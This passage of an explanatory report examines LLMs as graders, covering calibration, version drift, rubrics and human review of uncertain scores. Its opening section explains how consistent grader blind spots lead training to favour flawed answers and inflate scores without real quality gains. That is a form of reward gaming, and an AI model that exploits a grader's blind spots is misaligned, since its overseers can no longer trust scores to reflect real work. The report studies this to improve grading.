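Developers also use graders to train models. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a common way to turn the scores into a training signal:

signal = (answer's score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

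Subtracting the average score cancels grader A's severity. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels grader B's compression when B scores a mix of X's sound and flawed drafts. Grader C gives all those drafts an 8, so the model gets no signal to avoid the flaw.

In training, whether a grader's errors are random or consistent matters more than how common they are. The grader in the base-rate example passes 90% of sound answers and 30% of flawed ones. If its errors are random, sound answers still score higher on average, by 60 percentage points instead of the 100 a perfect grader would give. The model therefore still learns to produce sound answers, but more slowly.

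Now suppose the grader never recognises one kind of flaw, which makes up 30% of flawed answers, and catches every other kind. Its detection rate is still 70%. But answers with the unrecognised flaw always pass, while sound answers pass only 90% of the time, so training favours answers with that flaw. As they become more common, the detection rate drops, falling to 20% once they make up 80% of flawed answers.

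In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and consistent grading errors by training small models on arithmetic. They used a checker that knew the right answers, then added errors to its verdicts. Random errors and consistent rejection of some correct answers mostly delayed learning, with little effect on final accuracy. Consistently passing some wrong answers was worse. Depending on the pattern of errors, accuracy stopped improving too early or fell almost to zero, even though the checker's scores were high. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

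Gupta and Joshi reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 58 studies. In one, a model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 5% to 72% even with the verdicts on 40% of the questions reversed, and to 76% with all verdicts correct. Another model collapsed with 30% reversed, so random errors can still ruin training. In a programming study, imperfect tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, so scores can rise in training without a matching rise in quality.

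A grader's detection rate can also fall because the work gets better. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A detection rate measured before training may therefore overstate the share of errors the grader catches later. Much of the evidence in the review comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can check the answers. The size of these effects is less clear when an LLM grades essays or research.

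### Choosing between research proposals

Judging research is a demanding task for LLM graders because a wrong choice can waste months of work and there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair a model has to say which proposal an experienced researcher preferred.

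Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each research question. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The 19 models, all released by July 2026, agreed between 41% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Each model's figure is uncertain by about ±10 points, so their order means little. Only Fable 5 did better than chance by the usual standard, and only narrowly. If the results were independent, at least one of 19 guessing models would do that well about a third of the time.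 But Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which makes pure luck less likely.

These figures imply a small benefit from selection. If a grader chooses between two proposals, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart they are in quality, the share of the possible gain over random choice that it recovers is twice its accuracy minus one. That share is 20% for Fable 5 and 54% for the researchers.

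The models did worst when both proposals answered the same question, the comparison a funder makes after a call for proposals. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the rubric told them to focus on other qualities. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points on average.

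The test may make models look worse than they are. An LLM grader picked the best proposal from each group of four before the researchers saw any, which may have removed contrasts that are easy for models to judge. About 40% of the preferences came from one researcher. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models couldn't search the web.

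The human figure of 77% also depends on choosing clear cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. The discussions showed that 17% of disagreements came from someone misreading the proposal, 23% from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

A grader can also agree with researchers and still be wrong about which research will succeed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) tested predictions of which of two research ideas actually performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task, with access to related papers, was right 64.4%. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* reports 77.1% accuracy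 for small models trained on past results and 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. Trained models may therefore be better than experts at predicting benchmark results, though a benchmark result doesn't show whether the research was important.

### Reviewing finished papers

LLM graders look better when they review finished papers. The Unjournal pays experts, usually two per paper, to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro 45 of these papers and the same rubric the experts used. The experts and the model rated each paper from 0 to 100 relative to recent research in its area.

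The rank correlation between two experts' overall ratings was 0.43. It was 0.52 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average, but an average contains less random error than one expert's rating. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the correlation at 0.44. By this measure, GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

Pearson's correlation is less favourable, at 0.57 between experts but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. GPT-5 Pro tended to give moderate ratings to papers that the experts rated very high or very low. Some of that is regression to the mean, but compressing all the ratings uniformly wouldn't lower Pearson's correlation, so the lower figure suggests that GPT-5 Pro misjudged some papers badly. Such errors have little effect on an average over many papers, but they matter a lot when selecting the few best or worst. With only 45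 papers, all of these correlations are uncertain.

The researchers also compared GPT-5.2 Pro's criticisms of 14 papers with the experts'. It raised nearly all of the experts' main concerns about some papers but missed important ones about others. GPT-5.2 Pro itself judged which criticisms matched, so it may have erred in its own favour. The study doesn't give a detection rate for fatal flaws. The sample may contain few very weak papers, because The Unjournal selects papers it expects to be influential.

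### The case for LLM graders

The strongest argument for LLM graders is that the realistic alternative is often a non-expert or no review at all. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods on four sets of expert-marked work: school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents carrying out a biology task, and chatbot responses to harmful requests.

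Giving the model the whole rubric in one call was generally the most accurate method, and more elaborate ones often made the grades worse. When GPT-4.1 graded the chatbot responses, for example, its average error was 10% of the scale with the original rubric and 24% after another model had split the rubric into weighted parts. Smaller models may have done slightly better on the biology answers when they checked one required item at a time, but the difference could be chance.

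Dev and colleagues also recruited three non-experts to grade essays and another three to grade biology answers. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the non-experts on the essays and about as accurate or better on the biology answers.

| | Non-expert | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 47 essays | 5 hours | 10 seconds |
| Cost for 47 essays | $300 | $0.19 |
| Time for 48 biology answers | 4 hours | 16 seconds |
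| Cost for 48 biology answers | $240 | $0.16 |

The non-experts earned far more than typical online workers, but GPT-4.1 would have been about 400 times cheaper even if they had earned typical rates. The comparison leaves out the cost of the expert marks needed to check the grader. It also measures average error, which doesn't show whether a grader catches rare fatal flaws.

Expert review costs much more than LLM review. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite an estimate that peer review uses $1.5 billion worth of researchers' time a year in the United States alone, while a review by a capable model costs several dollars. At that price, a journal or funder can get a first opinion on every submission, including those no expert has time to read.

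An imperfect grader can also help experts use their time better. Suppose a panel can read only 100 of the 1,000 submissions in the base-rate example. About 70 will be sound if the panel picks at random from all the submissions, and about 88 if it picks at random from those the grader accepted. The panel can then look for the flaws in the remaining 12 or so, but it will never see the 70 sound submissions that the grader rejected.

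## Which corrections work, and what does each leave unsolved?

No single correction fixes every failure. A small set of human-scored examples can remove most of a grader's average severity, but it does less to correct scores that bunch into a narrow range and doesn't help the grader catch flaws it missed. A reference answer helps when a question has one right answer. Sending uncertain cases to people catches mistakes that vary from one grading to the next, but not the ones a grader makes every time.

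### Calibration on human-scored examples

To calibrate a grader, people score a sample of the submissions, and the user works out how to convert the grader's scores to match the human scores. The simplest conversion adds a constant. Sunkavalli tested several conversions on the Portuguese essays, fitting each to a random sample and measuring the error on 400 other essays. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, averaged over the graders.

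| Conversion | Calibration essays | Error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant | 10 | 167 |
| Constant | 30 | 162 |
| Constant | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Calibrating on ten essays brings most of the benefit, but an error of 160 points is still large. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. The uncalibrated graders did worse than that, and the calibrated ones did only a little better. Error in the human scores inflates all of these figures.

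Most of the remaining error comes from disagreement about which essays are better. The best possible straight-line conversion leaves:

error = standard deviation of human scores × √(1 − correlation²)

The graders' correlations with the human scores average about 0.52, which gives 154 points, so the straight line in the table had already reached its limit.

A constant can't undo compression, which causes errors in opposite directions. Adding 88 points to every score would correct the graders' average but leave the weakest fifth of essays 150 points too high and the strongest fifth 128 too low. (Regression to the mean exaggerates both gaps.)

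Stretching the scores can undo compression, but it magnifies the grader's mistakes too. Matching percentiles is one way to stretch them. The grader's top 5% of essays get the scores that people gave to their own top 5%, and so on down the scale, so the converted scores have the full human spread. Sunkavalli attributes the larger error of this method to overfitting, meaning that the conversion picks up quirks of the calibration sample. But stretching would cause about the same error even with unlimited calibration data. If two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, then:

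error = standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

This comes to about 176 points at a correlation of 0.52. The straight line with the smallest error, by contrast, gives the converted scores only about half the spread of the human scores. The user has to choose between a small average error and a full range of scores, unless they can find a grader that ranks the essays better.

Calibration greatly reduces pass-or-fail errors but still leaves too many. With the pass mark at 600, Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper graders, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Adding a constant to its scores, based on 100 essays, cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so 26% of essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these graders should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

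Rangel and Davalos tried a more flexible method on the American essays. They averaged the scores of the three best open-weight models, combined the average with the essay's length, and chose five cut-points that divide the result into six grades. One of their fits was:

combined score = −6.91 + 0.57 × average model score + 1.39 × log of the word count

All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3. This method gives it about 3.7, which falls in the band for a grade of 4, but the human raters gave it a 5. The table compares this method with simpler ones, all with a calibration set of 100 essays.

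| Method | QWK | Essays with a human 5 or 6 that also got a 5 or 6 | Essays off by 2 or more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.575 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 19.6% |
| Three models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 | 58% | 6.1% |
| Three models and length | 0.758 | 71% | 3.2% |

Adjusting the cut-points alone made the best model use the whole scale but tripled its large errors, the same trade-off as in the Portuguese essays. Also accounting for essay length avoided this trade-off and raised QWK slightly above the agreement between human raters (0.745). With only 25 calibration essays, QWK still reached 0.716.

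Length predicts the human scores well, which may mean that the raters overvalued long essays. If they did, the formula reproduces their mistake. It also rewards padding, since doubling an essay's word count adds 0.96 to the combined score, as much as a 1.7-point rise in all three models' scores. Rangel and Davalos therefore advise against using length when the scores have serious consequences. They recommend reporting how well length alone predicts the human scores, so that readers can see how much the LLMs add.

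A conversion fitted on one task may not work on another. When Rangel and Davalos fitted theirs on six essay topics and applied it to the seventh, QWK averaged 0.74, but on the topic with the longest essays it did worse than the best uncalibrated model. In Sunkavalli's audit, LLM graders' severity relative to people changed by as much as 0.84 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays.

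### Monitoring for version changes

A calibration can stop working when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
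| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the scoring shift between versions isn't predictable, even within one model family. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally able year groups, the second group would have seemed to do 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removes this false decline on average, and the remaining error is within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

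To detect such a change, a user can grade a fixed set of essays with both versions and test whether the average score difference is larger than chance would produce. With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus change took about 100 essays. The standard deviation of the score changes across essays was at least 47 points, so an average over 20 essays is uncertain by at least 47 ÷ √20, or about 10 points, which makes a 19-point change hard to distinguish from noise.

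The test doesn't need human scores, because it compares the new version with the old one. For the same reason, it can't show which version is more accurate. Users should store the old version's scores, since a provider can withdraw a model at any time, as happened with Sonnet 4 during the audit. About 5% of tests raise a false alarm, or two or three a year for a user who tests weekly.

The test measures only the average, so it would miss an update that made the grader more lenient with weak work and more severe with strong work by the same amount. It would also miss a drop in how often the grader catches fatal flaws unless the fixed set included flawed submissions. Twenty of those would be too few, because if the old version caught 18 flaws and the new one caught 14, chance could still explain the difference.

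### Separate calls for each criterion

In Sunkavalli's test, using separate calls roughly halved residual halo and reduced it for five of the six graders. This requires five calls per essay instead of one. Some halo can remain because each call still includes the whole essay, so a general impression can influence every score.

The test measured halo but not accuracy, and Rao and Callison-Burch found no general gain in accuracy from grading criteria separately. The method is therefore most useful when students or teachers rely on the individual scores, for example to see whether a student should work on grammar or organisation.

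### Rubrics and reference answers

A reference answer can matter more than detailed criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade all the answers. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and all six combinations of model and effort level both wrote and graded answers. For 12 of the questions, Lin then removed first the criteria from the rubric and then the official answer.

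| What the graders received | Agreement among graders | Change in average score | Spread between the writers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6% of full marks | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4% of full marks | 68% |

Agreement is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all graders give identical scores. The spread is the median across the five questions on which the writers' scores clearly differed.

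Without the answer key, the graders became more lenient and separated good answers from bad ones less well. The loss was mostly on questions where a grader has to look up the answer in the key, and there the separation fell to about a third of its original size. It didn't fall at all on a mathematics question and a civics question that the graders could solve themselves. This fits the earlier finding that a grader without an answer key depends on its own knowledge.

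With the full rubric, more reasoning effort hardly changed the scores, and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 graded no more reliably than the cheaper models. An exam board with a good answer key may therefore gain little by paying for a stronger grader.

However, no person marked the answers, so the graders could have agreed on wrong scores. In Lin's two checks, blank answers always got zero and official answers averaged 99% of full marks. But the writers averaged between 79% and 93%, so the study has little weak work and can't show whether the graders held a fixed standard. It also can't show whether references help with essays. Three of the 12 questions had no official answer to remove, and the essays got nearly the same scores whatever the graders received.

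A reference answer can help a grader tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can mislead the grader when many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader checking answers that were either right or wrong had a balanced accuracy of 91.9% with the correct answer, 85.2% with background knowledge instead, and 64.5% with neither. Part of the advantage from having the correct answer was automatic, because the correct answers being graded repeated the reference. When a grader in the same paper checked summaries against a single reference summary, it flagged more sentences that contained no error, though the increase was small enough that it could be chance.

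The wording of a rubric matters too. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming question whose rubric called for deducting a point if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often deducted the point from students who had written that you can't divide by 0. With this rubric, 45% of the answers got the wrong score. After the researchers reworded it to accept any explanation of the idea, 14% did, though that figure comes from different LLMs. They also removed model solutions from their prompts because these sometimes led the grader away from the rubric.

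### Rating scales

A scale from 0 to 5 may bring LLM scores slightly closer to human ones. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the students' average scores and the LLMs' average scores was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

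These differences are small, and the best scale depended on the task. It was 0 to 10 for chatbot answers and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The choice of model mattered more. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for a small Mistral model. The people changed scales along with the LLMs, so the result doesn't show which group's scores improved.

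Girrbach and colleagues found fewer ties on a ten-point scale than on a five-point one, which seems to favour longer scales. But Li and colleagues' shorter scale didn't force ties, because it allowed fractions. A user who wants whole-number scores may still lose information by choosing a 0-to-5 scale.

### Verdicts computed from the findings

A program can compute the verdict from the grader's list of findings, for example by failing any submission with a critical finding, as Liu and colleagues suggested for their research auditor. The auditor labelled a flaw critical in 22 of their 23 flawed artifacts, so this rule would have rejected at least those 22. The auditor's own scores reached the acceptance threshold for 17 of the 23.

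Without clean copies, we don't know how many sound artifacts the rule would have rejected because of a mistaken "critical" label. *Into the Unknown* uses a similar all-must-pass rule, whose false alarm rate is also unknown because every submission in the main test failed.

These are partial tests of the proposal. A direct test would take a single set of findings on flawed and sound submissions and compare the grader's own verdicts with the verdicts a rule computes from them. Even a successful rule would act only on flaws that the grader reports and labels correctly. Gates have the same limit, though combining the grader with rule-based checks can partly overcome it.

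### Sending uncertain cases to people

Korthals and colleagues tested a method called SURE, which sends an LLM grader's least certain scores to a person. The LLM grades each answer 20 times, and the most common score becomes the grade. If fewer than 70% of the 20 scores match that grade, it counts as uncertain and a person grades the answer again.

The study used 46 students' answers to 130 questions from a programming course. Up to four people graded each answer, and the researchers treated the most common score as correct. They set the threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

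| Grader | Answers scored correctly with SURE | Human grading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78% | 42–59% |
| GPT-5-nano | 87% | 40–80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | 78–87% |
| All three combined | 93% | 26–58% |
| People only | 91–95% | |

The combined graders were about as accurate as a person and still saved time. Human review also prevented the largest errors. On one assignment, graded on a ten-point scale, the combined graders' unreviewed scores put a student's grade 3.2 points outside the range of the human grades. With review, the largest such error was 0.4 points.

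The researchers simulated human review by replacing the score for each uncertain answer with one that a human grader had already given. Those graders' scores also defined the correct score, so sending more answers to review almost automatically raised the measured accuracy. This explains part of the combined graders' lead, because they sent the most answers to review.

A single grader would almost never send a confident miss to a person. Suppose an answer has a fatal flaw, and each of the 20 gradings either catches it and gives a low score or misses it and gives a high one. If the gradings are independent, the 70% threshold gives these results:

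| Share of gradings that miss the flaw | Chance that a person sees the answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

SURE sends work to a person when the grader's repeated scores disagree, so the review works best on flaws the grader catches about half the time and is almost useless for flaws it nearly always misses. A better grader can make this problem worse. In a further test, GPT-5 scored very consistently whether it was right or wrong, so few of its errors reached a person. With GPT-5, SURE saved 93% of the human grading time and put 87% of the course grades within the human range.

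Adding other models can reveal some mistakes that a single model makes with high certainty. If three models each do a third of the gradings and one always disagrees with the other two, certainty falls to 67%, low enough to trigger a review. With GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral, a programming model, combined, 96% of the course grades fell within the human range. But the time saved dropped to about 40%, because the weaker models also disagreed with GPT-5 when it was right.

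A panel can't expose an error that all its members make. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 84 errors that a specialised grading model had made with high confidence, and the median verdict of three LLM graders repeated 73 of them. A median can hide one grader's dissent, so sending every disagreement to a person would have exposed more than the 11 errors that the median didn't repeat. But all three graders usually made the same error.

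The remaining option is to have people check a random sample of the scores the grader is certain about. If the grader missed a fatal flaw in 5% of these cases, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though reviewers still have to recognise the flaw. The check gives a rough estimate of how common these confident misses are, but it can't identify the ones outside the sample.

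### Estimating grader effects with a regression model

Before correcting a grader, a user needs to know what kind of error it makes. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a regression model that separates the causes of a score. Their basic version assumes that behind each whole-number score there is a hidden, continuous one:

hidden score = average + effect of the grader + effect of the model that wrote the answer

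Cut-points divide the hidden scale into the scores that graders actually give. The chance of getting a score of j or lower follows from:

log(chance of j or lower ÷ chance of a higher score) = cut-point j − hidden score

For example, suppose the cut-point between a 5 and a 6 is 0, and an answer has a hidden score of 0.5 with a human grader and −0.5 with an LLM grader. The human then has a 38% chance of giving it a 5 or lower, and the LLM has a 62% chance. The regression estimates each grader's effect with a range of plausible values, so the user can see whether an apparent difference in severity might be due to chance.

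Adding a term to the regression for each combination of grader and writer shows whether a grader favours its own model's answers. A term for each combination of grader and question shows whether graders disagree more on some questions than on others. With many graders, the regression can treat people and LLMs as two groups and estimate an average for each. The estimate for a grader with few scores then draws partly on the scores of other graders in its group.

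Estimating each grader's severity is more informative than calculating a single agreement figure. In one example, the graders' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below zero, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's estimated severity, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity, which calibration can correct. The researchers simulated all the data in their examples, so these show how the method works, not how real graders behave.

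The basic regression can't represent compression, because all graders share the same cut-points and each grader's effect is the same for weak and strong work. A user could give each grader its own cut-points, or let its effect vary with quality. In the second case, the measure of quality has to be independent of the scores being modeled, or regression to the mean will look like compression again. To study missed flaws, the user could plant flaws in some submissions and estimate how much each grader lowers its score. Even with these additions, the regression only measures the errors, and the user still has to correct them.

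### Remedies compared

In this table, a dash means that the remedy isn't aimed at the failure or that the studies above didn't measure its effect.

| Remedy | Severity | Compression | Halo | Missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | Corrects the average | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fitting cut-points to human scores | Corrects the average | Restores the range, but can increase large errors | – | No effect |
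| Regrading a fixed set after updates | Detects changes | Detects changes only if the user compares weak and strong work | – | Detects changes only with many flawed submissions |
| Separate call for each criterion | – | – | Halved it in one test | – |
| Reference answer | Reduced leniency on exam questions | Widened the spread where graders needed the key | – | Helps if there is one right answer |
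| Scale from 0 to 5 | Slightly better agreement with people | – | – | – |
| Verdict computed from findings | – | – | – | Acts on reported flaws, but not on unreported ones |
| Human review of uncertain scores | Reduces it where scores vary | – | – | Catches inconsistent misses, but few confident ones |
| Regression model | Measures it | Measures it with extra terms | – | Measures them if the user plants flaws |
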